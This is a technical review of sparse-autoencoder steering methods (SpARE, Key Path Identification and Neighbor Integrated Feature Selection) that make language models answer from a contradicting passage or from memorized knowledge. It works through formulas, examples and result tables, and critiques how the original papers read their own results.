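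Next, SpARE compares each selected feature's average activation in $D_C$ and $D_M$. If feature $i$ has a higher average in $D_C$, it becomes a context feature, and that average becomes its target value $z_{Ci}$. Otherwise it becomes a memory feature, and its average in $D_M$ becomes its target value $z_{Mi}$. All other entries of the target vectors $\mathbf{z}_C$ and $\mathbf{z}_M$ are zero.

SpARE ranks features by one criterion and assigns them to context or memory by another, and the two can occasionally conflict. Suppose a feature is active for 80 of 100 context answers with a strength of 1, and for 20 of 100 memory answers with a strength of 5. It is active four times as often for context answers, but its average strength is 0.8 for context and 1.0 for memory, so SpARE would treat it as a memory feature. Zhao and colleagues don't say how often this happens.

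Zhao and colleagues point out that the activation vectors $\mathbf{z}_C$ and $\mathbf{z}_M$ are orthogonal because no feature is in both groups. But the features' decoder vectors can still overlap, so removing a context feature can also weaken a memory feature.

### Editing the hidden state

With the targets fixed, SpARE can steer a new prompt. It encodes the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at the last token into activations $\mathbf{z}$ and works out two amounts for each feature. When steering toward memory, they are

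$$z_i^- = \min\{z_i,\, z_{Ci}\}, \qquad z_i^+ = \max\{z_{Mi} - z_i,\, 0\}.$$

SpARE calculates how much of each context feature to remove and how much of each memory feature to add. It never removes more than a context feature's current activation, so it leaves inactive context features unchanged. It adds only enough of a memory feature to raise it to its target. Features that SpARE did not select have targets of zero, so both amounts are zero for them.

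The decoder then turns these amounts back into directions. Writing $g$ for the decoder, the edit is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\left(-g(\mathbf{z}^-) + g(\mathbf{z}^+)\right) = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)\,\mathbf{f}_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. The decoder's offset $\mathbf{b}$ appears in both terms and cancels. To steer toward context, SpARE swaps $\mathbf{z}_C$ and $\mathbf{z}_M$.

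Suppose a context feature has an activation of 3.0 and a target of 2.0, and a memory feature has an activation of 0.5 and a target of 1.5. SpARE removes $\min\{3.0, 2.0\} = 2.0$ of the first and adds $1.5 - 0.5 = 1.0$ of the second. With a strength of 1.8, the edit subtracts 3.6 times the first decoder vector and adds 1.8 times the second. Other activations would lead to different edits:

| Feature | Activation | Target | Multiple of decoder vector added |
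|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 3.0 | 2.0 | −3.6 |
| Context | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.9 |
| Context | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.8 |
| Memory | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The minimum and maximum, which Zhao and colleagues present as limits that prevent negative activations and excessive additions, only work that way at a strength of 1, and all of their final settings are higher. In the first row, subtracting 3.6 from 3.0 leaves −0.6, and in the fourth row the memory feature reaches 2.3 instead of 1.5. At a strength of 2, any context feature that starts at or below its target ends up as far below zero as it started above it. The SAE never produces negative activations, so the edit moves the hidden state to a point that the SAE's dictionary doesn't describe.

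A simpler approach would be to change the activations directly and replace the hidden state with the decoder's output, $g(\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{z}^- + \mathbf{z}^+)$. Zhao and colleagues report that this brought accuracy down to nearly zero, which they attribute to the information that the SAE loses when it reconstructs a hidden state. Editing $\mathbf{h}$ itself avoids the problem. At a strength of 1, the edit is equivalent to

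$$\mathbf{h}' = g(\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{z}^- + \mathbf{z}^+) + \left(\mathbf{h} - g(\mathbf{z})\right),$$

where the last bracket is everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Their second reason is that activations in an SAE can't be negative, which would limit how far $\alpha$ could strengthen the edit.

SpARE edits only the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. It does not edit later answer tokens, but they still depend on the first answer token, and attention can carry information to them from the edited position. The edit adds little computation because the SAE processes only one hidden state at each edited layer.

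### The settings

Zhao and colleagues chose the settings using the 128 held-out questions for each dataset and model. The worked examples also came from these questions. They first fixed the strength at 1 and tried values of $K$ from 0.01 to 0.1, then tried strengths from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2. They kept the settings that best switched the model's answers from one source to the other.

| Model | Edited layers | $K$ | Strength $\alpha$ |
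|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13 to 16 | 0.07 | 2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 12 to 15 | 0.06 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 to 25, 29 to 31 | 0.01 | 3 toward context, 1.8 toward memory |

For Llama-3-8B, these layers include layer 14, where the conflict signal peaks, and layer 16, where the selection signal peaks. Zhao and colleagues did not try other layers for Llama-2-7B, because no public SAEs existed for it and training one took about 300 hours on an A100 GPU. Training the four SAEs for this model therefore took about 1,200 GPU hours, although Zhao and colleagues call SpARE training-free. For Gemma, the $K$ of 0.01 and the strength of 3 are both at the edge of the ranges they describe, so better values may lie outside those ranges.

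SpARE doesn't need many examples. Its performance improved as Zhao and colleagues increased the number used to estimate mutual information from 8 to 128, but only slightly beyond that. When they varied the number used for the target values, they saw no improvement until they reached 64. They conclude that SpARE needs at least 128 examples.

They also list every feature they selected for Gemma. Counting the entries gives these totals:

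| Layer | Memory features | Context features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 45 | 62 | 107 |
| 24 | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| 25 | 18 | 37 | 55 |
| 29 | 24 | 33 | 57 |
| 30 | 26 | 31 | 57 |
| 31 | 32 | 33 | 65 |
| All six | 163 | 238 | 401 |

These 401 features are about 0.05% of the six dictionaries. At layer 23, the 107 selected features account for about 1% of the total mutual information, so the average selected feature scores about 12 times as high as the average feature in the layer. The other 99% is spread over features that SpARE does not edit, and some of it is probably noise from the estimator.

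### How well it works

Zhao and colleagues compared SpARE with six other methods. One of them, SEA, comes in two versions.

- TaskVec replaces the hidden state at one layer with the average hidden state from context answers or from memory answers.
- ActAdd adds one of these averages to the hidden state and subtracts the other.
- SEA computes steering vectors from positive, negative and neutral examples. It has a linear version and a nonlinear one called SqExp.
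- DoLa compares the model's final predictions with those from an earlier layer.
- CAD compares the model's predictions with and without the passage.
- In-context learning (ICL) changes the worked examples in the prompt. They pair contradicting passages with either context answers or memory answers, to show the model which source to use.

The first table gives $\text{EM}_M$, the percentage of memory answers, when steering toward memory.

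| Method | NQ-Swap, Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap, Llama-2-7B | NQ-Swap, Gemma-2-9B | Macnoise, Llama-3-8B | Macnoise, Llama-2-7B | Macnoise, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.6 | 22.2 | 26.3 | 19.0 | 22.4 | 17.1 |
| TaskVec | 24.2 | 24.9 | 29.9 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 28.9 |
| ActAdd | 37.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 | 26.2 | 27.5 | 29.8 |
| SEA, linear | 21.0 | 23.7 | 24.4 | 12.8 | 15.6 | 28.1 |
| SEA, SqExp | 13.6 | 16.7 | 23.8 | 14.2 | 16.2 | 28.1 |
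| DoLa | 25.5 | 16.5 | 20.6 | 16.5 | 15.7 | 19.8 |
| CAD | 33.7 | 31.2 | 41.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| ICL | 43.7 | 31.7 | 43.1 | 29.5 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 35.5 |

The second gives $\text{EM}_C$, the percentage of context answers, when steering toward context.

| Method | NQ-Swap, Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap, Llama-2-7B | NQ-Swap, Gemma-2-9B | Macnoise, Llama-3-8B | Macnoise, Llama-2-7B | Macnoise, Gemma-2-9B |
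|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42.7 | 41.7 | 46.0 | 69.4 | 62.4 | 59.3 |
| TaskVec | 41.9 | 38.3 | 45.5 | 88.5 | 86.9 | 59.3 |
| ActAdd | 51.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| SEA, linear | 43.6 | 47.7 | 53.0 | 69.8 | 67.3 | 60.3 |
| SEA, SqExp | 57.1 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 61.5 |
| DoLa | 44.3 | 33.5 | 15.9 | 68.5 | 51.0 | 23.3 |
| CAD | 65.7 | 54.7 | 63.1 | 78.7 | 70.1 | 64.1 |
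| ICL | 73.4 | 63.3 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| SpARE | 77.7 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

SpARE has the highest score in all 12 columns. For Llama-3-8B on NQ-Swap, steering toward memory raises memory answers from 26.6% to 47.5%, and steering toward context raises context answers from 42.7% to 77.7%. SpARE also makes the model less sensitive to the choice of worked examples. Across five sets of examples, the standard deviation for context answers in this setting was 8.4 points without steering and 1.2 with SpARE.

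Some of the margins are small, though. On NQ-Swap, Gemma gives the memorized answer 44.1% of the time with SpARE and 43.1% with ICL, which has a standard deviation of 3.6. For Llama-3-8B's memory answers on Macnoise, SpARE and ICL differ by 1.2 points, and ICL has a standard deviation of 4.2. For Llama-2-7B's context answers on Macnoise, SpARE leads TaskVec by only 0.4 points. All the methods used the same sets of examples, so a set-by-set comparison could show whether these gaps are consistent, but Zhao and colleagues report only averages and standard deviations.

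SpARE's largest leads over ICL, around 40 points, are for context answers on Macnoise. ICL did worse there than no steering, so these leads partly reflect ICL's poor performance. The abstract also reports a 15% advantage for SpARE over contrastive decoding, which includes CAD and DoLa. Against CAD, the better of the two, SpARE's average lead is 15.3 points when steering toward context but only 6.4 when steering toward memory.

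ActAdd and TaskVec may also be at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues tried both methods at different layers and kept the best result, and they describe TaskVec as replacing the hidden state at a single layer. SpARE edits four or six layers at once, so some of its lead could come from editing more layers.

Zhang and colleagues later tested SpARE, but only to steer the model toward the context. They used questions the model had answered from memory despite a contradicting passage, so the scores without steering are close to zero.

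| Model | NQ-Swap, ICL | NQ-Swap, SpARE | Macnoise, ICL | Macnoise, SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22.8 | 68.8 | 9.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 48.8 | 15.5 | 54.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 13.7 | 69.5 | 7.5 | 43.0 |

This is good evidence that SpARE's effect is real, since a different group reproduced it and one of the models was new. SpARE's lead over ICL is also far larger than in the original NQ-Swap results, probably because Zhang and colleagues kept only questions where the model had ignored the passage. That removed the questions ICL would have got right without changing the model's answer.

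### Why is it harder to steer toward memory?

SpARE scores much lower when it steers toward memory than toward context, and not only because the models start with fewer memory answers. On NQ-Swap, 73.4% of Llama-3-8B's answers were not memory answers before steering, so SpARE could have gained up to 73.4 points toward memory. It gained 20.9, or 28% of the possible improvement. Toward context, it gained 35.0 of a possible 57.3 points, or 61%. The difference is larger on Macnoise, where SpARE achieved 15% of the possible improvement toward memory and 75% toward context.

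Zhao and colleagues confirmed the pattern by looking only at questions where the model had to switch between memory and context. Every method they tested was better at switching the model from memory to context than the reverse. They attribute this to a general preference for context that earlier research had found in language models.

Another possible reason is that the context answer is always in the prompt, where the model can copy it, while the memory answer has to come from its weights. If the weights don't contain the answer, steering can't produce it. Zhao and colleagues describe a closed-book check for the 128 held-out questions, but not for the questions in the main results, so the highest achievable $\text{EM}_M$ could be well below 100%.

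The formula for CAD suggests a way to find out. CAD starts from the log-probability of a possible next token with the passage in the prompt, $\ell_{\text{with}}$. It then compares this with the log-probability without the passage, $\ell_{\text{without}}$, and adds the difference times a coefficient $\alpha$:

$$\text{score} = \ell_{\text{with}} + \alpha\left(\ell_{\text{with}} - \ell_{\text{without}}\right)$$

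Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to −0.8 to steer the Llama models toward memory. This gives a weight of 0.2 to the prediction with the passage and 0.8 to the prediction without it. At −1, the passage would have no effect, and CAD would give the model's closed-book answer.

Anyone who distrusts a passage can also leave it out. Zhao and colleagues do not report how well the models answer the test questions without a passage, so it is unclear how close 47.5% is to the limit, or whether steering toward memory works better than deleting the passage. SpARE could still be useful when the passage contains other information the answer needs, but these short factual questions don't test that.

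When SpARE steered Llama-3-8B toward memory on NQ-Swap, 52.5% of the model's answers did not match $M$. In their main results, Zhao and colleagues also don't report how many of these answers matched $C$ and how many matched neither $M$ nor $C$.

One experiment tested whether steering changes answers that already come from the desired source. For example, if the model gives the memory answer $M$ without steering, it should still give $M$ when SpARE steers it toward memory. SpARE did about as well as ICL in both directions. CAD was the best at preserving context answers but failed to preserve many memory answers. The test doesn't cover questions without a conflict, where SpARE also turns some correct answers into wrong ones.

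### Taking the method apart

To find out which parts of SpARE matter, Zhao and colleagues first edited one layer at a time in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Editing layers near the middle of each network worked best. These are roughly the layers where their probes detected conflicts most accurately. They take this match as support for detecting a conflict and then steering at the same depth, but it doesn't show that SpARE works by changing the conflict signal. They also note that earlier studies found the middle layers important for representing tasks in general.

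They then tested three reduced versions of the method on NQ-Swap.

| Version | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove only | Removes features of the unwanted source and adds nothing | 0% for both answers |
| Add only | Adds features of the wanted source and removes nothing | Worse than no steering |
| Input-independent | Uses the full target values for every prompt | About the same as no steering |

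The first result is the most surprising because the model gave neither the passage's answer nor the memorized one after the context features were removed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SpARE effectively removes the features behind the original behavior. But if the context features only favored the passage, the model should answer from memory at least some of the time without them. Some of the selected features may be necessary for answering the question at all. Alternatively, the removal may be too strong. If Zhao and colleagues used the same strengths as in the full method, the edit would push many features below zero, with nothing added to compensate. Repeating the test with a strength of 1 or less would help separate these explanations.

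The failure of "add only" is also hard to explain if each group of features simply promotes one source. Adding and removing features may have to balance each other, perhaps because the decoder vectors overlap or because either change alone moves the hidden state too far from its usual range.

The input-independent version skips the minimum and maximum. It subtracts the full target of every context feature and adds the full target of every memory feature, whatever their current activations. In the earlier example, it would subtract 3.6 times the context feature's decoder vector even if that feature were off. The edit is therefore the same vector for every prompt, much like ActAdd's. With Llama-3-8B on NQ-Swap, ActAdd raised memory answers from 26.6% without steering to 37.9%, while the fixed edit built from SAE features had almost no effect. Much of SpARE's advantage over ActAdd may therefore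 come from adjusting the edit to each prompt.

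## Which of the selected features do the work?

SpARE edits hundreds of features at once, so its results don't show which of them change the answer. To find out, Zhang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B with one feature at a time, adding the decoder vector of each context feature that mutual information selects in layers 30 and 31. They counted how many of 200 development questions switched from the memory answer to the context answer. Most features switched relatively few answers. A small number switched many more, and some of these did better alone than SpARE did with all of the layer's context features.

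The features with the highest mutual information were not the most effective. In layer 30, weak features ranked near the top, and the most effective one ranked lower. SpARE keeps every feature above its cutoff, so it can only include a good feature with a low rank by also including the weak ones ranked above it.

The comparison probably makes the single features look somewhat better than they are. SpARE selects just over 30 context features in each of these layers, and the best one's score will tend to be too high if the same 200 questions are used both to pick it and to score it. The edits also differed in strength, because Zhang and colleagues steered with each single feature at twice its highest recorded activation, whereas SpARE uses average activations, which are usually much lower. Neither the selection nor the edit strength explains why the single features differed so much from one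 another.

### Predicting the answer without changing it

Zhang and colleagues think the ranking fails because features activate one another. Suppose a strong feature pushes the model to answer from the passage and also activates three weak features. All four will be active before such answers, so they will have similar mutual information with the answer. But adding a weak feature does little, because its activation is only a side effect of the strong one.

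*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) suggests another reason. It distinguishes input features, which activate strongly on particular text, from output features, which have a clear effect on the text the model generates. One of its input features activates on tokens such as "primary". Steering with it had no meaningful effect on the model's output, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing the word "primary". Mutual information depends only on when a feature is active, so it doesn't separate input features from output features.

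Both explanations imply that a researcher has to edit a feature to find out what it does. *CorrSteer* (2025) does this for steering in general. It selects features whose activations during generation correlate with success at a task, then amplifies them to see whether the results improve.

### Key Path Identification, step by step

Key Path Identification (KPI), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, also tests features by editing them, and it looks at how they affect each other. It has six steps:

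1. Rank the features of each layer by mutual information, as SpARE does, and keep the top ten context features as candidates. For Gemma-2-9B, this covered layers 18 to 36 and gave 190 candidates.
2. Steer with each candidate alone on ten prompts. In its own layer and every later layer, record the five features whose activations rise the most.
3. Draw an arrow from the steered candidate to each recorded feature that is also a candidate.
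4. Rank all candidates by their number of incoming arrows.
5. Steer with each of the top-ranked candidates alone on 200 questions. The one that corrects the most answers determines the key layer.
6. Steer with the top-ranked candidates in the key layer and the layers before it, all at once.

The rise in step 2 is an average over the ten prompts. If $a_v(x)$ is the activation of feature $v$ on prompt $x$, and $a_v^{(u)}(x)$ is its activation when only feature $u$ is steered, then

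$$\bar\Delta_{u\to v} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x}\left(a_v^{(u)}(x) - a_v(x)\right).$$

Here is a small example with two candidates in each of three layers. It leaves out arrows from a feature to itself, which the definition allows.

| Candidate | Layer | Arrows to | Incoming arrows | Answers corrected alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | C, E | 1 | 60 |
| B | 1 | A, C | 0 | not tested |
| C | 2 | E | 3 | 120 |
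| D | 2 | C, E | 0 | not tested |
| E | 3 | none | 4 | 90 |
| F | 3 | E | 0 | not tested |

If KPI keeps the three candidates with the most incoming arrows, it keeps E, C and A. Of these, C corrects the most answers, so layer 2 is the key layer. KPI then steers with A and C. It drops E, which has the most arrows, because E is in a later layer.

Zhang and colleagues compare a feature with many incoming arrows to a bottleneck, where many paths meet. But features in later layers receive more arrows simply because more candidates can reach them. In Gemma, a candidate in layer 36 could receive arrows from all 190 candidates, while one in layer 18 could receive them only from the ten in its own layer. Choosing a key layer by its effect on answers corrects for this. It also avoids edits in later layers, which Zhang and colleagues consider redundant because the edit at the key layer already affects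 those layers.

Building the graph for Gemma took 3.9 hours on one A100 GPU. The selection was fairly stable, even though it used only ten prompts. When Zhang and colleagues used 200 instead, 73% of the top 15 features stayed the same for Gemma and 87% for Llama-3-8B.

### What KPI adds to the hidden state

SpARE calculates a separate edit for each prompt, while KPI makes the same edit every time. At each selected layer $l$, it changes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to

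$$\mathbf{h}'^{\,l} = \mathbf{h}^{l} + c\sum_{i\in\mathcal{P}_l} m_i\,\mathbf{f}_i,$$

where $\mathcal{P}_l$ is the set of selected features in that layer, $m_i$ is the highest activation on record for feature $i$, and $c$ is a strength coefficient shared by all features. For Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B, the values of $m_i$ come from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. Zhang and colleagues measured them for Llama-3-8B on a larger dataset.

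With Gemma on Macnoise, KPI selects eight features and uses $c = 0.9$. Feature 84485 in layer 28 has a maximum activation of 60.3, so the edit adds $0.9 \times 60.3 = 54.3$ times its decoder vector.

| Layer | Feature | Highest activation | Multiple of decoder vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 76071 | 33.9 | 30.5 |
| 25 | 39999 | 21.4 | 19.3 |
| 25 | 77008 | 38.5 | 34.6 |
| 26 | 7425 | 26.5 | 23.9 |
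| 27 | 644 | 47.6 | 42.8 |
| 27 | 123319 | 31.5 | 28.4 |
| 28 | 84485 | 60.3 | 54.3 |
| 28 | 9032 | 88.5 | 79.7 |

The edit is large, adding 90% of each feature's highest recorded activation to its current activation. Zhang and colleagues say the strength has to be high because they edit so few features.

For each pair of model and dataset, KPI selected between 8 and 15 features. Each model's key layer was the same on both datasets: layer 28 for Gemma, 18 for Llama-3-8B and 23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Six of Gemma's eight Macnoise features also appear in its NQ-Swap list, as do six of Llama-3-8B's ten, but only three of Llama-3.1-8B's ten. NQ-Swap and Macnoise passages differ in style, so features that appear in both lists are less likely to reflect the peculiarities of one dataset.

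### How much better is KPI?

Zhang and colleagues tested KPI on sets of 200 questions that the model had answered from memory despite a contradicting passage. They counted an edit as successful if Qwen3-14B classified the model's new answer as the one in the passage. They also tested Steering Target Atoms (STA), which edits many SAE features at once. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed STA in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, mainly to make models less toxic.

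| Method | NQ-Swap, Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap, Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap, Gemma-2-9B | Macnoise, Llama-3-8B | Macnoise, Llama-3.1-8B | Macnoise, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| STA | 61.2 | 24.0 | 31.7 | 47.2 | 38.3 | 14.8 |
| SpARE | 68.8 | 48.8 | 69.5 | 55.7 | 54.3 | 43.0 |
| KPI | 72.8 | 50.7 | 79.3 | 63.8 | 58.5 | 75.8 |
| KPI's lead over SpARE | 4.0 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 4.2 | 32.8 |

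KPI has the highest score in every column, while in-context learning and CAD never score above 23%. The abstract reports that KPI improves accuracy by 18% on average over the best method that edits many features, but this is a relative improvement. Averaged over the six columns, KPI scores 66.8% and SpARE scores 56.7%, a difference of 10.1 percentage points.

More than half of the total gain comes from Gemma on Macnoise. Without that column, KPI's average lead falls to 5.6 points, or 9% in relative terms. The smallest lead, 1.8 points, amounts to fewer than four questions out of 200. For Llama-3-8B on NQ-Swap, the lead of 4.0 points is smaller than the reported spread of KPI's score (±4.3).

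Zhang and colleagues blame SpARE's low score for Gemma on Macnoise on its choice of layers. SpARE skips layer 28, which KPI identifies as the key layer. They argue that SpARE can't locate the important layers because it tests many features together, so the weak ones hide the effect of the strong ones. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report running SpARE on layers 24 to 28, the ones KPI edits in this setting. Without that test, it isn't clear how much of KPI's gain comes from better features and how much from better layers.

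SpARE's 43.0% also looks low next to its original results. With the same layers, $K$ and strength, Zhao and colleagues reported 88.0% context answers for Gemma on Macnoise, although they included questions the model hadn't answered from memory. Without steering, the model gave the memory answer to 17.1% of questions. If SpARE had corrected only 43% of those, it would have needed a context answer on 97% of all other questions to reach 88.0%. That is possible, but SpARE more likely worked less well in the new setup. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues use a prompt template with three one-sentence examples about Einstein, Paris and Alexander Graham Bell, while Zhao and colleagues took their prompt examples from the datasets.

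With Llama-3.1-8B, all the SAE methods and single features did worse on NQ-Swap than on Macnoise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that steering depends on the quality of the SAE, but they used the same SAEs for both datasets, so SAE quality alone can't explain the difference.

KPI has only been shown to steer the model toward the passage, which Zhang and colleagues assume it should follow. They never try to steer it toward memory, which was the harder direction for SpARE.

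### Does the graph matter?

KPI edits fewer features than SpARE, in different layers and with larger additions, and it tests features by steering with them. Any of these differences could explain its better results, and the reported experiments only partly separate their effects.

Zhang and colleagues found that the eight Gemma features worked better together than any one of them did alone. Combining features therefore helps, but this doesn't show that counting arrows is a good way to choose them. A direct test would steer with each of the 190 candidates alone, without using the graph, and keep those that correct the most answers. If that worked as well as KPI, the graph would still be useful, but mainly for saving computation, since building it takes 1,900 steered prompts and testing every candidate on 200 questions would take 38,000.

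The arrows are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe them as causal interactions, in the sense that steering with one feature raises the activation of another. But this can happen just because the two features have similar directions. A vector added at layer 26 is still part of the residual stream at layer 28, where it raises the activation of any feature with a similar direction. Zhang and colleagues found features close to layer 28 whose decoder vectors were very similar to that of the key feature, and adding the key feature's own vector in earlier layers worked about as well as adding it at layer 28. Some of the features in a key path may therefore be versions of a single direction rather than separate steps in a computation.

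Another test shows that mutual information is still useful as a rough filter. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of candidates per layer but kept the number of steered features fixed. The table shows how many answers the final edit corrected.

| Candidates per layer | Gemma-2-9B, Macnoise | Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 114 |
| 10 | 150 | 141 |
| 15 | 140 | 139 |
| 20 | 146 | 136 |
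| 30 | 135 | 132 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 30 made the results worse, so the features ranked 11th to 30th did not help KPI. With only 5 candidates, Llama-3-8B lost 27 corrected answers. Ranking by mutual information therefore seems to place most of the useful features in each layer's top 10, but not in the right order.

### Other ways to score a feature

Mutual information is one of several scores that researchers use to select features. The simplest alternative is the difference of means, which compares a feature's average activation before context answers and before memory answers:

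$$\Delta a_i = \bar z_{C,i} - \bar z_{M,i}$$

A second score measures only how often a feature is active, regardless of how strongly. *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used it to find features for following instructions. Each prompt was run with and without an instruction such as "Translate the sentence to French", and a feature's score was the share of pairs in which the instruction switched it on. Knowledge conflicts don't produce such pairs, because the model gives only one answer to each question. The equivalent is the difference in frequency, $\Delta f_i$, which is the share of context answers with the feature on minus the share of memory answers with it on.

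STA keeps a feature only if both measures, $\Delta a_i$ and $\Delta f_i$, are each above a threshold. Wang and colleagues calculate both from the tokens of finished answers, whereas SpARE uses the last token of the prompt.

These scores can disagree completely. Take three features, each measured on 100 context answers and 100 memory answers:

| Feature | Difference of means | Difference in frequency | Mutual information |
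|---|---|---|---|
| On for 90 context and 10 memory answers, always at strength 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.53 bits |
| On for 10 context answers at strength 20, off for all memory answers | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 bits |
| Always on, at strength 2 for context and 1 for memory answers | 1.0 | 0 | 1 bit |

The second feature ranks highest by difference of means, the first by difference in frequency, and the third by mutual information. With both thresholds at 0.5, STA would keep only the first feature.

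The choice of score made little difference on knowledge conflicts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, by Liu, Wang and Zou, compares all four scores on NQ-Swap. Steering toward the passage raised Llama-2-7B's success rate from 38.1% to between 68.5% and 70.0%, depending on the score, and Gemma-2-2B's from 41.1% to between 58.5% and 59.8%.

This seems to contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues, where SpARE beat STA by 8 to 38 points. But the two methods in that comparison also edit the hidden state differently: SpARE's edit varies with the prompt, while STA always adds the same vector. Liu and colleagues describe a single formula for building the steering vector, whichever score selects the features. Most of SpARE's lead over STA therefore probably comes from its editing method rather than its choice of features.

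### Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection

Liu and colleagues agree that the top-ranked features aren't the best set, but they propose a different remedy. They first varied the number of selected features from 100 to 1,500, editing only layer 14. Success rates generally rose quickly and then leveled off, and no score kept improving throughout. They take this as a sign that many of the additional features have no effect or a harmful one.

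To test the ranking more directly, they kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random sample from ranks 51 to 150. They repeated this 32 times, and some of the resulting sets did better than the original top 100.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the order within ranks 51 to 150 meant nothing, about half of the random sets would beat the original. Even if the order were somewhat informative, a few of the 32 would probably beat it by chance. The test shows that the top 100 isn't the best possible set, but it doesn't show how to find a better one.

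Liu and colleagues' method relies on feature splitting, the tendency of an SAE to divide one concept among several similar features. Splitting lowers the score of each part. In the earlier example, a feature scored 0.278 bits because it was on for 80 of 100 context answers and 20 of 100 memory answers. If the SAE instead split it into four features, each on for 20 of the context answers and 5 of the memory answers, each would score only 0.039 bits, about a seventh of the original, although each might steer the model just as well.

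Liu and colleagues looked for signs of feature splitting by training linear probes to separate the two kinds of answers. They compared each feature's direction with the probe's using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Similarity mostly fell quickly down the ranking, but a few low-ranked features were still very similar to the probe direction. The researchers suspect that these are the parts of split features that the ranking misses.

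Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (NIFS) is meant to recover them. To choose $k$ features, it starts with a pool of the top $2k$ under any of the four scores. It takes the highest-ranked feature as a core feature and adds its nearest neighbors, the features in the pool with the most similar decoder vectors. It then repeats this with the next feature in the ranking until it has $k$ features.

For example, with $k = 6$ and two neighbors per core feature, the pool contains the features ranked 1 to 12. If the nearest neighbors of feature 1 are features 4 and 9, and those of feature 2 are features 7 and 11, NIFS selects features 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. Ordinary selection would take features 1 to 6.

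Neighbors get less weight than core features. NIFS multiplies a neighbor's steering activation $\bar z_i$ by its highest similarity to any core feature:

$$\bar z_i' = \bar z_i \cdot \max_{j\in\text{core}} \cos(\mathbf{f}_i,\mathbf{f}_j)$$

A neighbor with an activation of 5 and a similarity of 0.4 would therefore get an activation of 2.

The table shows the success rates on knowledge conflicts, averaged over five random seeds. An asterisk marks gains with $p < 0.1$.

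| Score | Llama-2-7B | With NIFS | Gain | Gemma-2-2B | With NIFS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 68.5 | 68.6 | 0.1 | 58.5 | 59.7 | 1.2* |
| Frequency (SAIF) | 68.9 | 70.7 | 1.8* | 58.9 | 59.5 | 0.7 |
| Both (STA) | 70.0 | 71.2 | 1.2 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 1.1* |
| Mutual information (SpARE) | 69.7 | 71.3 | 1.6* | 59.8 | 60.1 | 0.3 |

All eight gains are positive, but they average only one point. Four are significant at $p < 0.1$, a more lenient threshold than the usual 0.05. The gains were similar on Gemma-3-12B, a larger model, ranging from 0.3 to 1.6 points, but Liu and colleagues report no significance tests for that model. NIFS probably helps a little on knowledge conflicts, but far less than steering itself, which added about 17 to 32 points.

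It is also unclear whether the neighbors are parts of split concepts. Liu and colleagues list five core features for reducing toxic language in Gemma-2-2B, with automatic descriptions of what each one responds to. The pair with the most similar decoder vectors (0.54) is a feature for differing perspectives in relationships and one for women's health issues in the workplace. Features for medical test results and punctuation marks have a similarity of 0.44, while pairs with an obvious connection, such as strong anger and profanity, have similarities of only about 0.2. In these examples, a similar decoder vector is a poor sign of a similar meaning. Automatic descriptions can be wrong, but the evidence for feature splitting would be stronger if the descriptions of neighboring features matched.

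The effect of the weighting is uncertain too. The results for NIFS without weighting are labeled as toxicity results for Gemma-2-2B, but their baseline numbers are identical to those for knowledge conflicts in Llama-2-7B. If these are actually the conflict results, the weighting changed the success rate by between −0.2 and +0.9 points.

### Ten features or hundreds?

KPI steers with about ten features, while SpARE and NIFS use hundreds. In the two later methods, Zhang and colleagues try to remove redundant features, whereas Liu and colleagues deliberately add features similar to those already selected.

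These apparently conflicting results can be reconciled. Liu and colleagues never tried fewer than 100 features in their comparison of set sizes, so they can't rule out that ten would have been enough. They also steer with average activations, while KPI uses values close to the maximum or above it. If two features have similar decoder vectors, adding both has much the same effect as adding one more strongly. A method that adds each feature weakly may therefore need many similar features to match the effect of a few added strongly.

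Work on other tasks also suggests that the set of useful features can be small. He et al. steered with 15 features by default and argued that one feature is not enough for an instruction. For translation into French, the 13th feature in their ranking still promoted French words, but the 14th and 15th seemed unrelated to the task.

Comparing the total vector each method adds to the hidden state would be one way to settle the question. If the vectors for KPI and SpARE point in nearly the same direction, the number of features matters less than it seems. None of the three papers reports this comparison.

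Zhang and colleagues also mention that a model can have several circuits that do the same job. KPI finds one set of features that works, but other sets might work too. Even if steering a small set changes the answer, the unsteered model may not rely on that set to choose between the passage and its memory.

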